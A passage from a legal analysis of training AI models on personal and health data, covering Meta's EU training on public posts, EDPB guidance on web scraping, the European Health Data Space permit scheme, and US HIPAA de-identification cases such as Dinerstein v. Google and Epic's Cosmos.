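Whether Schrems is right depends on how good the alternative has to be. The EDPB requires one that would work "just as effectively". Under that standard, Meta can argue that volunteers might be too few in the smaller languages or might write differently from everyone else, much as patients who answer a hospital's letter may differ from those who don't. But in a footnote the EDPB also quotes a 2008 opinion by an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought it enough for the alternative to perform adequately.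 Forty million volunteers would have a good chance of meeting that standard. Schrems's 10% is an estimate, but Meta had the burden of proof, and it could compare a model trained on a sample of posts with one trained on all of them.

### The balance and what users could expect

The balancing test weighs the developer's interest against the effects on the people whose data are used. The Board considers how private the data are, how many people they concern, what the use may lead to, and whether people could reasonably expect it. Safeguards can tip the balance towards the developer, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

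The Cologne court counted in Meta's favour that anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines, so training on them would rarely cause the social or professional harm that can follow when a secret comes out. Against Meta, the judges recognised that a model may memorise and reproduce personal details, that ordinary users cannot see how it works, and that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta does not train on minors' own accounts, but the judges also took into account that adults and schools post photographs of children.

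Under recital 47 of the GDPR, the relevant expectations are those people could have at the time and in the context of data collection. The factors the EDPB mentions include whether the data were public, how the person and the controller are connected, the service's privacy settings, and whether people know that their data are online. Neither a notice that meets the GDPR's transparency rules nor a line in a privacy policy creates an expectation by itself.

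The court found that users could expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Meta had withdrawn that plan, but the judges thought its general intention was clear by then. They refused to judge what users should expect by other companies' web scraping.

People who posted on Facebook in its first two decades, such as someone sharing holiday photographs in 2010, therefore had no reason to foresee this use. The court still declined to stop Meta from using the older posts. It was entitled to treat users' expectations as one factor among several, but the Court of Justice had been stricter in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. There, the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was on a very large scale and users could not reasonably expect it.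 That case concerned Meta's tracking of people across other websites and apps, which is more intrusive than using public posts. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Meta may train on the older posts, but it makes them the weakest part of Meta's argument that its interests outweigh those of users.

Meta's case relied largely on the right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person may object to processing based on legitimate interest on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The Board counts an unconditional opt-out offered before processing begins as an additional safeguard, because the person needs no such grounds. The Cologne judges found Meta's 2025 objection form easy for an average user to use, and noted that anyone left in doubt was free to object. Users could also make their posts private,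 although some would lose an audience they wanted.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing. Taylor Wessing (2025) was more cautious about what the judgment means for other companies. It did not read the judgment as blanket permission, and pointed out that users are more likely to expect training that improves the product they use. A shop that trains an unrelated model on its customers' emails would have a harder time justifying the training.

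The consumer association also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting pieces of Facebook and Instagram posts into one unstructured training set did not count as combining data, because Meta did not link a person's Facebook account to their Instagram account.

### Illness in other people's posts

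Suppose a woman posts publicly about her multiple sclerosis, and her brother posts publicly that she is back in hospital. Both posts contain her health data. Even if Meta passes the balancing test, it needs an exception under Article 9 to train on them.

Her own post may fall under the exception for data a person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice asks whether she meant, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. Choosing a public setting could be enough. The exception does not cover her brother's post about her, because she did not publish it. She may not know it exists, and may not have an account.

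Even a few such posts may bring Meta's whole dataset under the Article 9 ban. In the 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that when data are collected in bulk and the sensitive items cannot be separated from the rest at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set "if it contains at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies. A collection of public posts from across Europe will contain one. Read literally, the ruling would prevent Meta from training on the collection unless it could separate out the sensitive items or find an exception for them. The EDPB repeated the ruling in its 2024 opinion but left Article 9 outside its analysis, so the opinion does not resolve the problem.

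The Cologne court held that the ban covers third parties' data only once they ask for it to be removed. In its view, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains, Meta may use the brother's post until his sister asks for her data to be removed from the post or the training set. The judges reasoned that the EU legislature had recognised in the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI systems, that developers need huge amounts of text and images to train large models. They were not certain, and indicated that they would refer the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

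There is a similar precedent in *GC and Others* (2019), where the Court of Justice held that the ban binds a search engine operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when a person asks it to remove a link. Without such a limit, nobody could run a search engine, because the operator cannot check every page for mentions of someone's illness.

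The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) reached a different view in August. The Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), a Dutch consumer foundation, had requested an injunction on 27 June, more than two months after Meta's announcement. The court refused because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. But the judges added that Meta was very probably breaching Article 9 where registered users had posted sensitive data about people without accounts, as Hamburg's commissioner had told them at the hearing. They also held that a court cannot weigh such data against Meta's interests, since Article 9 does not provide for balancing.

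Their answer to the comparison with search engines is persuasive. A person can look up their own name in a search engine but cannot look through Meta's training data. If the ban depends on a request, it does not protect people who cannot find out that they should make one. Meta also selects posts and copies them into its own dataset, whereas a search engine points to pages that others have published.

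Moos (2025), a German data protection lawyer, supported the aim of limiting the Article 9 ban but thought the Cologne court's reasoning was vulnerable. He cited a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice read "health data" broadly enough to include online pharmacy orders for non-prescription medicines. The argument from the AI Act is not strong either. The Cologne judges themselves noted that the Act leaves the GDPR in force, and a legislature can know that developers want a lot of data without exempting them from the rules on health data.

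Under current law, the Schleswig judges have the better argument, although their remarks on Article 9 did not decide the case. The Cologne court was right that a literal ban would have drastic results, but that is a reason for the Court of Justice or the legislature to limit the ban, and neither has yet done so for AI training.

The Cologne decision also does not cover people's conversations with Meta's assistant, because the consumer association had limited its application to public posts. Someone who asks the assistant about a lump in their breast has not made anything public, so Meta would need another exception to train on that question.

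### The draft guidelines on web scraping

Most developers have no social network of their own and scrape their text from the web, using programs that visit and copy pages. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organisations that scrape data or reuse a scraped dataset. They exclude data that a company already holds, so they do not apply directly to Meta's use of its own users' posts. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October.

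The Board expects developers to limit what they collect from the start. They should set precise criteria, such as pages in a certain language or on a certain subject, rather than let a program follow every link it finds. They should consider using synthetic data, and filter out bank transactions or location data they do not need. They should also leave out sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly refuse scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists pages automated visitors should avoid. As a further safeguard, they can exclude pages that require a login.

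During collection, software can remove items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, but this does little for health data in ordinary prose. "Dad starts chemo on Monday" has no such format, and a filter for medical words would also remove the news, textbooks and public health advice from which a model learns about chemotherapy.

Legitimate interest is the usual legal basis for scraping. The Board does not expect scrapers to obtain consent, because they have no relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them. Scrapers also may not treat a site's lack of a robots.txt file as its users' consent. The Board would generally find that a developer meets the balancing test if, for example, it uses only freely accessible text that people have manifestly made public themselves, limits memorisation, makes it easier for people to exercise their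 rights and names its sources. A company that gathers voice recordings for a voice generator without protecting the data or preventing malicious use would fail the test.

A scraper must also inform people, but not always individually. If it collects twenty years of forum posts by thousands or millions of people whom it cannot contact, it may publish a notice instead. The notice should describe the data, their sources and the crawler. The Board also recommends a searchable list of the pages scraped. But a developer that uses two years of discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, including their names and email addresses, must notify each member.

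The Board also draws on *GC and Others* for special category data, but it asks for more than the Cologne court did. A developer may rely on that ruling only if its processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's, if it collects sensitive data only incidentally, and if it cannot readily tell what sensitive data it is collecting. It must also take precautions without waiting for a request. These include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as it is found, testing whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, and monitoring the finished system's output. The Board warns that this is not a general exemption.

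Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the Board admits the technical limits but does not always adjust its demands to them. For example, the Board concedes that a developer may not know what it has collected, yet expects it to delete any health data. The criticism is fair, but the Board has little room to ask for less. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* notes that explicit consent is not feasible here and that the other exceptions are narrow. Without the search engine ruling, the ban would probably apply.

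If a court applied the same reasoning to Meta, the company would probably have heavier duties than a scraper. Meta runs the platforms and can contact the people who post on them, so its "powers and capabilities" are greater. It could, for instance, let people without accounts search for posts that name them.

### Whether an objection works after training

If a user objects before training begins, Meta can leave out the posts on that user's account. A user who objects a year later can keep their account's posts out of later training runs, but Meta has already trained the existing model on them. The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. Developers can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or filter its output, which hides the information without removing it.

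This is why the Board's 2024 opinion recommends a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and using it, and an opt-out from the outset. Meta's six weeks served that purpose for people who read and understood the notice. The Cologne judges thought the period was long enough, though they accepted that average users can hardly judge the technical questions behind the decision.

The objection protects third parties much less well. The brother can keep his post about his sister out of the training set by objecting or making his account private, but her objection has no effect on his account. Nobody could object for the page of a school, kindergarten or business, so a parent who disliked a class photograph would have to persuade the kindergarten to take it down or stop showing it publicly. The court recognised these gaps but still expected the safeguards to have a practical effect overall.

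noyb argued in its May 2025 letter to Meta that the company should have asked for opt-in consent. The difficulty of undoing training supports this, since a person who misses the notice loses a choice that they cannot fully recover. Consent would not make the training reversible, because someone who withdrew it later would face the same trained model. But it would keep out the posts of everyone who did not answer, whereas under Meta's scheme silence puts them in.

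For account holders, noyb has the better case. Meta could have asked them, and has not shown that it needed the posts of those who would have refused. The regulators reply that a clear warning and an easy way to object reduce the intrusion enough, which is plausible for recent posts but less so for those from before June 2024. Consent would do little for the sister, however, because her brother can agree to the use of his own data but not hers. Even a training set of only volunteers' posts would contain health data about other people who were never asked.

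### Later claims

noyb's letter threatened Meta with an EU-wide injunction and claims for damages. In November 2026 noyb still listed the injunction in its public register of collective actions as "planned". SOMI went further and brought a new collective action in Germany in February 2026, seeking damages for users whose data Meta had used for AI training (MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026)). Unlike its application in Schleswig, this claim does not depend on urgency.

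When the Board issued its 2024 opinion, a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi warned in Euronews (2024) that it gave national regulators so much discretion that enforcement could become inconsistent. The regulators in Hamburg and Dublin later disagreed about Meta, as did the courts in Cologne and Schleswig. A German court that reaches the merits could ask the Court of Justice to settle the Article 9 question, unless the proposed GDPR article on AI changes the rules first. The member states approved the proposed article in October 2026, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation".

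## The European Health Data Space: a statute in place of consent

Developers who want health records will soon have a statute to rely on, which Meta lacked when it trained on public posts. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), under which hospitals and other holders must hand over records for secondary use once a public authority has issued a permit. Patients may opt out, but nobody has to ask for their consent. Developers can apply for permits from 26 March 2029.

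The legislature deliberately replaced consent. Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states set their own conditions for the use of health data, including consent. Recital 52 of the new regulation removes that power for secondary use under the EHDS, but member states may still set stricter rules for a few sensitive categories. The regulation also provides the safeguards that the GDPR requires for research on health data without explicit consent.

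The law obliges hospitals to supply the records, so they no longer have to work out whether training a model is compatible with treating patients. The developer still needs its own legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For a company this will usually be legitimate interest, so its application will involve the same balancing test that the Cologne court applied. Hospitals and researchers can keep their existing arrangements, including those based on consent.

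### One application, from request to permit

Suppose a French company wants to train a fracture detector on X-rays from French and Finnish hospitals. It applies to a health data access body, the authority each country appoints to decide on such requests. One application can cover both countries, but each country's body decides about the records held there. Either body may recognise the other's permit but does not have to.

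Article 51 lists 17 categories of data that holders must make available. The X-rays come under electronic health records. Other categories include reimbursement claims, genomes, clinical trials and data from wellness apps. Companies that develop medical products must also supply data, so the French company may have to share its data with a competitor. A dataset that contains trade secrets is not exempt, but the access body must protect the secrets and refuse access if it cannot deal with a serious risk of infringement.

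Article 53 permits six purposes, three of them only for public bodies. The company would rely on scientific research related to health care, which includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". Its research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technology, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or devices, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors.

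A manufacturer will find this easier to satisfy than the EDPB's six factors for scientific research. Recital 61 counts the further development of existing products as research, so a company that only wants to improve a detector already on sale could qualify. It must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. Article 61 does not make clear whether publishing the detector's error rates would be enough or whether the company would have to publish the model itself.

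Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance, raising their premiums or offering them a worse loan. It also forbids using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. An insurer therefore could not obtain the X-rays to set its prices. It is less clear whether Article 54 would apply if the company trained a model for hospitals, lawfully took it out of the scheme and later sold it to an insurer. The article restricts the processing of data obtained through a permit, and a model that contains no personal data is arguably no longer such data. The access body could rule out such a sale by attaching a condition to the permit.

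The company must also explain why anonymous records would not be enough. It could say that it needs codes to link each patient's images. If the access body agrees, the company gets pseudonymised images, and only the access body or a trusted third party holds the key to the codes. The access body also checks the company's legal basis, expertise and precautions against misuse.

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and may take three more. The hospitals then have three months to supply the images, and the body may extend this deadline by another three. After that, the body normally has two months to make the images available. The company can therefore expect to wait eight months, or fourteen if the body uses both extensions in full. A permit lasts for up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more.

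The access body may charge for handling the application and preparing the data, and may pass on the hospitals' costs. Fees must be in proportion to these costs, so a hospital cannot charge what the images are worth to the company. Countries may reduce fees for public bodies, university researchers and very small firms. The body must give an estimate before it issues the permit, and an applicant who then withdraws pays only the costs incurred so far.

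### Working inside the secure environment

The company never receives a copy of the X-rays. Its engineers work on them remotely in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that the access body provides. Only people named in the permit may enter, each through an individual account, and the operator must log who enters and what they do. The company may bring in its own datasets if it describes them in its application, which must also list the software and computing power it needs.

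*D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an environment could work. This non-binding specification comes from TEHDAS2, a joint project in which national institutions prepare for the EHDS. Staff of the access body would combine the hospitals' records and replace the names in one environment, then transfer the result to a second one, where the company works. The engineers should find this second environment much like an ordinary desktop computer without open access to the internet.

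The paper objects to one of the regulation's safeguards, the logging of everything a researcher does. It argues that this violates the researcher's privacy and produces more data than anyone can usefully examine, and it favours putting the effort into checking what leaves the secure environment. But Article 73 requires logs of "activities" as well as of access, and without activity logs an access body would struggle to show that an engineer had searched the images for a particular patient.

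If the images come from two countries, the Commission may provide a shared environment at the request of the national bodies. Otherwise the developer might have to train across separate environments, a technique that Lehväslaiho and colleagues describe as still under active research.

### Whether the trained model may leave

Article 73 allows users to download only non-personal data, and the access body must check each download request for personal data. The article does not mention trained models, so the company may take its detector out if the access body is satisfied that the detector contains no personal data. If a country has designated a hospital as a "trusted health data holder", the hospital runs the environment for its own records and would presumably carry out the check.

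A model that fails the check has little commercial use, because the company cannot install it in other hospitals. Health data in the environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, and this presumably includes any model that contains such data. A company that took personal data out anyway could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

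The regulation does not tell the access body how to do the check. According to Lehväslaiho and colleagues, checking can be straightforward for computer code or for totals from large registers but "outright impossible" for a complex mix of data. A neural network with millions of parameters is closer to the complex mix, since a reviewer cannot tell by reading the parameters whether they store a patient's image. Developers also tend to ask for intermediate results, so a reviewer may face many requests from one project.

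*Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from HIC, a centre in Dundee with its own research environment, suggests that applicants list the steps they have taken to reduce the risk of disclosure from their model, such as testing for overfitting. An overfitted model follows its training records so closely that it may reproduce them. An access body could require similar tests as a condition of the permit, so that the developer knows before training which tests the model must pass.

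Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose training researchers to anonymise their own results, keeping a copy of everything exported, and examining the copy more thoroughly if a concern arises. This may work for tables of averages, but it is a poor substitute for reviewing a model in advance, because the company may have installed the model in hundreds of hospitals by the time someone finds a patient's data in it. The proposal would also be hard to reconcile with Article 73, which requires the review before the download.

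### The opt-out and the room left to member states

Under Article 71, anyone may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may reverse that choice later. Each country must provide a simple way to opt out. This right is stronger than the GDPR's right to object, which requires a personal reason. It also covers hospitals and GPs in one scheme, whereas patients in England had no way to keep all their records out of Foresight's training data.

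The opt-out applies only to permits issued after a patient opts out. If she opts out the day after the access body issues the company's permit, the company may keep using her X-rays for as long as the permit lasts, which could be ten years. Anyone who wants to be sure their data is never used must therefore opt out before the first permits are issued in 2029. The opt-out also has no effect where the holder can no longer tell which records are hers, and the holder does not have to collect extra information to find out.

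Countries may pass laws that override the opt-out. Only a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation that carries out such tasks or acts for a public authority, may then apply for the records of people who opted out. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or "scientific research for important reasons of public interest", which could include research on rare diseases. The applicant must show that it cannot obtain equivalent data in time by other means. The French company could not use this route for its own product, but it might be able to if a health ministry commissioned the detector.

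Member states may also impose stricter measures for the most sensitive records, including genomes and other molecular data, and data from wellness apps and biobanks. The regulation does not specify whether these measures may include consent. Recital 52 mentions the exception immediately after its ban on national consent rules, which suggests that a country could require consent for genomes. Another country might argue that this defeats the purpose of a common scheme. Countries may also require an ethics review, but the review may not require consent on ethical grounds.

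### Who is missing from the data

Recital 54 justifies an opt-out by the need for "exhaustive and representative datasets", but gives no figures for how much smaller or less representative datasets would be if researchers needed consent. An example with invented rates illustrates the possible effect. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 patients with X-rays, or 10%, are frail. When asked for consent, 60% of the other patients agree but only 30% of the frail patients do, because more of them are too ill to answer. The dataset then contains 57,000 people, of whom 3,000, or about 5%, are frail. Under an opt-out that 5% of the others and 10% of the frail patients use, it contains 94,500 people, of whom 9,000, or about 9.5%, are frail.

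The developer loses two thirds of the frail patients by asking for consent instead of offering an opt-out. It might not notice the effect on the detector, because the test images also come from patients who consented. If the detector makes more mistakes on frail patients' bones, a test with too few of them will overstate its accuracy in use. The developer can correct the proportions by counting each frail patient about twice, but this works only if the frail patients who agreed resemble those who did not, and the frailest may be missing altogether.

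Refusals can distort a dataset under an opt-out as well. Even where the national refusal rate is low, such as England's 5%, the rate in a particular group may be very different. If a country has 40 patients with a rare bone disease and half of them opt out, the national rate barely changes but research on that disease loses half its data. People with psychiatric illness or HIV may have more reason to refuse than people with broken wrists.

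The calculation supports the opt-out as a way to get better data, but it does not show that the added patients have agreed. Most of the patients who raise the total from 57,000 to 94,500 would not have answered a request for consent, and the opt-out treats their silence as permission. The case for treating it that way has to rest on the public benefit of the research and on the safeguards. The Commission must evaluate the opt-out's effects on research and on fundamental rights by 26 March 2033, four years after the scheme opens.

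### Trust, confidentiality and commercial users

Patients who learn that companies can train on their records without asking may tell their doctors less. The regulation addresses this mainly by requiring access bodies to publish applications, permits and refusals with their reasons, and to report the results of each project. But few patients will read these notices, so the opt-out protects them only if countries explain it well before 2029.

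Trust also depends on whether the controls work. *From regulation to realisation* (Tauscher, Kari and Gersch, 2026) designed an environment to meet the regulation's requirements and evaluated it with realistic scenarios. The environment worked well for duties that software can enforce as a step in a process, such as holding results for review before release. Enforcing permit conditions and recording a complete audit trail remained open problems. This matters for AI developers because software cannot easily enforce a condition such as "use these images only to detect fractures".

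Doctors also object, because they promise their patients confidentiality but the EHDS gives them no power to refuse a request on a patient's behalf. An access body can impose a daily penalty on a holder that misses its deadline or withholds data with the clear intention of obstructing their use. Supporters reply that the company sees only coded records and faces heavy fines for trying to identify anyone. These safeguards reduce the harm from a disclosure, but doctors still cannot keep their promise in full unless the patient opts out.

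Many family doctors will be exempt from the duty because the regulation excludes individuals and very small businesses. Countries may remove this exemption, however. CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, asked that countries that do so be allowed to let an intermediary do the work for small practices, and the regulation permits this. The exemption will make it harder to study conditions that family doctors treat without referring patients to a hospital.

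Part of the objection to commercial users is that patients' records may help a company build a profitable product while the hospital recovers only its costs. Recital 61 mentions products at "affordable and fair prices", but the permit criteria in Article 68 do not include a price test. Supporters can reply that companies make most medical devices, so excluding them would keep many useful detectors from patients. That is a good reason to admit companies, but not to give them the data at cost. A country that wants a return for its health service will have to seek it in another way, for instance when its hospitals negotiate to buy the finished product.

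### Finland's head start

Finland passed a law on the secondary use of health and social data in 2019 and has had a central permit authority, Findata, since 2020, so it offers an early test of the EHDS's basic design. Findata has also influenced the new scheme directly. *D6.3 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, 2025), a TEHDAS2 draft on how to process permits, has a Findata employee as its first-named author.

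Finnish experience gives reason for caution about the secure environments. Lehväslaiho and Lodenius, who led the writing of the specification, work at CSC, a Finnish computing centre that runs services for sensitive data. They and their colleagues warn that such environments are slow and expensive to build, and that cheap ones cost more to run because staff must do more by hand. They expect researchers to ask for long extensions to avoid losing datasets they have spent months cleaning. They add that an access body would need experts in every field of health research to check every export properly. A tool for verifying anonymity is under development in Finland, but a country that starts from nothing in 2029 will have to build this expertise while applications arrive.

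These warnings concern the technology, but a permit scheme should also be judged on how long applicants wait and what they pay. The EHDS's deadlines will do little to shorten waits if access bodies lack the staff to meet them.

### What is ready in December 2026

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use start in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have named their access bodies; the Commission must have set the requirements for secure environments and the templates for applications and permits |
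| 26 March 2029 | Applications open for most categories of data, including X-rays |
| 26 March 2031 | Genomes and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health are added |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the Union can join the cross-border network |

The Commission fills in the details through binding implementing acts. On 7 April 2026 it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026), which sets up the board that helps national authorities work together. Two others reached consultation in 2026. One covers how holders must describe their datasets, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026). The other covers HealthData@EU, the network that will carry applications between countries, and was open for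 comment until 29 September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). For AI developers, the act on secure environments matters most, because it could set a common procedure for checking what leaves them. The regulation sets no deadline for the act on fees.

TEHDAS2 has published most of its guidance, which is not binding. Its *Results by user group* lists documents on subjects including applications, fees, permitted purposes, the opt-out and anonymisation. Guidance on access from outside the Union was still in draft in May 2026 (TMF's *Schriftliche Zusammenfassung der Q&As zur Online-Workshopreihe* (2026)), and the project ends on 31 December.

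The guideline on anonymisation is the one most relevant to trained models. MRCT Center's *TEHDAS2 public consultation on Draft guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (2025) objected that the draft required assessments of re-identification risk without providing a way to measure it. TEHDAS2 has since published the final version, dated 24 March 2026, and acknowledges that countries still need to harmonise their privacy criteria. Until they do, the French and Finnish access bodies could examine the same fracture detector and disagree about whether it may leave the secure processing environment.

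## De-identified hospital records in the United States and Australia

Under the European Health Data Space, a developer works in a closed system on coded records that the law still treats as personal data. An American hospital can instead remove the identifiers, after which federal health privacy law no longer applies to the records and the hospital may pass them to an AI company without asking the patients. In Australia, a chain of radiology clinics relied on a similar rule to supply millions of scans to a developer. The protection such rules give patients depends on what a record still reveals after the identifiers are removed.

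### Whom HIPAA binds and how records leave it

The American law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule binds health plans, the clearinghouses that process health transactions, and doctors and hospitals that conduct standard transactions, such as billing, electronically. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient records for them. A technology company does not come under HIPAA merely because it holds health data.

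HHS, the US federal health department, explains in its guidance that the Privacy Rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of de-identified data. A hospital does not need a contract with the recipient. If the hospital later works out who a patient is, the record becomes protected again. A recipient outside HIPAA that does the same may breach a contract or another law, but not the Privacy Rule.

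According to *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), California's consumer privacy law requires a business that wants to treat consumer data as de-identified to guard against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind every recipient to the same terms by contract. Voters added these conditions in November 2020. HIPAA imposes no such duties on those who receive de-identified hospital records.

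HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record. Under one of them, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must cut dates down to the year and put everyone over 89 into a single group. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, the American postcode, if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

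Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Knowing about studies that re-identified similar records does not by itself count as actual knowledge. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple to apply, and does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

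Expert Determination requires someone with statistical expertise to find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small". The expert considers what other information the recipient could reasonably obtain, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit on the risk and does not require the expert to have a particular qualification. It can ask to see the analysis, but the hospital does not need prior approval.

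An expert may delete details, replace them with broader categories or alter them slightly. The risk of identification depends heavily on which details remain. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of Americans, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. Rijo reports two competing estimates for the second combination, 87% and 63%.

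Even when a record is unique, identifying the patient requires a source that contains names, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two.

Hospitals can also share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but keeps towns, ZIP codes and exact dates. It remains protected health information, but according to UC Center for Health Informatics' *UC Health Epic Data for Research Policy Update*, hospitals may use it for research, public health and health care operations without the patient's authorisation if the recipient signs a data use agreement. Both *Dinerstein v. Google* and the Epic models involve limited data sets.

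### Dinerstein v. Google

In 2017 the University of Chicago and its medical center began working with Google on models to predict readmissions and other medical events. The university supplied the records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued both organisations on behalf of all these patients. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sets out the allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage.

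The University of Chicago had left dates of service and doctors' free-text notes in the records. A second hospital in the same research, at the University of California, San Francisco, had supplied neither. Because its records contained exact dates, Chicago could not rely on Safe Harbor. The researchers described the records as "de-identified" in their published article, but the agreement with Google called them a "Limited Data Set", which is a different category under HIPAA. Dinerstein argued that the university had obtained either no expert determination or a wrong one.

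Dinerstein's main argument was that Google could identify patients using data it already held. He had carried a smartphone with Google applications, which he said sent the company his location. If Google's data showed one phone entering the emergency department at two in the morning on 7 June and leaving the hospital three days later, and only one hospital record had matching times, Google could link that record to the phone's owner. An outsider would lack the location history that supplies the name. Dinerstein did not allege that Google had linked any records this way, and the agreement prohibited the company from identifying anyone.

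HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on state law. He claimed, among other things, that the university had broken its promises of confidentiality and that both defendants had intruded on his privacy. The admission form told patients that the hospital might share their information for approved research with commercial value, and that they would not be paid. But the hospital's privacy notice promised to get written permission before selling medical information, and Dinerstein objected that the university had received a licence to use Google's trained models.

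The district court dismissed the case in September 2020. It decided, in what it called a "close call", that a broken contract without financial loss was enough of an injury to bring a case, but it rejected the contract claim on other grounds. On 11 July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that Dinerstein could not bring any of his claims because he had not shown a concrete injury that had happened or was imminent.

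midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) summarises how the appeals court dealt with each supposed injury. The transfer of records without names had not harmed him, and a broken promise was not a sufficient injury by itself. He had lost no money, and Google's gain was not his loss. The risk that Google would identify him later was too speculative, since it had agreed not to and had made no attempt. The same court had allowed victims of credit card breaches to sue over future harm, but there the data had already been exposed and the risk of fraud was substantial.

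The appeals court decided only that Dinerstein could not sue. It did not decide whether the university had properly de-identified the records. The decision is therefore a narrower win for privacy compliance officers than the major one described in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023).

The decision also means that a patient would need evidence that Google had matched records to phones to start the lawsuit that might uncover the matching. Google would do any matching on its own computers, where no patient could see it. In England, Andrew Prismall's claim over the Royal Free records failed instead because of the variety of people in the class, but there too the courts never ruled on whether the transfer was lawful.

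### The models trained on Epic's Cosmos

The American company Epic Systems makes the record software that many hospitals use. It combines records from its customers in a database called Cosmos, which by August 2025 held data on more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, mostly in the United States. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Comet on the medical histories of 118 million adults. Like Foresight, these models predict a patient's next medical event from the earlier ones.

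*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that uses a much larger dataset of 191 million patients, 49 million of them under 18. The researchers trained the model on records from 172 million of these patients and kept the rest for testing. When the model estimated adults' risk of dying within a year of an outpatient visit, it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who did not about 92% of the time.

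Epic receives the records under a contract with each hospital. Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), in the version for a hospital group in North Carolina, requires the hospital to send a limited data set covering all patient encounters. The hospital gives Epic and the other participants a perpetual licence to use the data for purposes that include research and improving Epic's software. If the hospital later leaves Cosmos, the data it has already sent remain available. The hospital is also responsible for determining that it may lawfully share the data.

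Epic then produces a de-identified version by Expert Determination, with help from Privacy Analytics, a specialist company. According to Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023), this version leaves out the patient's state, county, ZIP code, marital status and preferred language, and the hospital's name. It also leaves out diagnosis codes for events the public might know about, such as natural disasters. Epic shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, up to 30, and reduces an adult's date of birth to the year.

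The papers on both models describe their training records as de-identified, which presumably means this version or a successor. HIPAA's limits on purpose do not apply to de-identified records, so Epic does not have to show that building a model counts as research or health care operations.

HIPAA requires neither the patient's consent nor an opt-out at either step, whereas European patients can opt out of having their records used through the European Health Data Space. Some US states have stricter rules, and Epic says it adjusts what a hospital sends to comply with them. The dataset is large partly because HIPAA doesn't require consent, and Waxler and colleagues report that its American patients largely resemble the national population.

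Epic adds protections that HIPAA does not require for de-identified data. Users may not download records or try to identify patients, and Epic logs their queries. Only organisations that contribute data normally get access, and none may sell it. These controls resemble those of a European secure environment, but they are set by contract, and Epic both runs the system and trains the models. The contract creates a council of participants to oversee the rules, and both the council and Epic must approve any changes.

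### I-MED's scans in Australia

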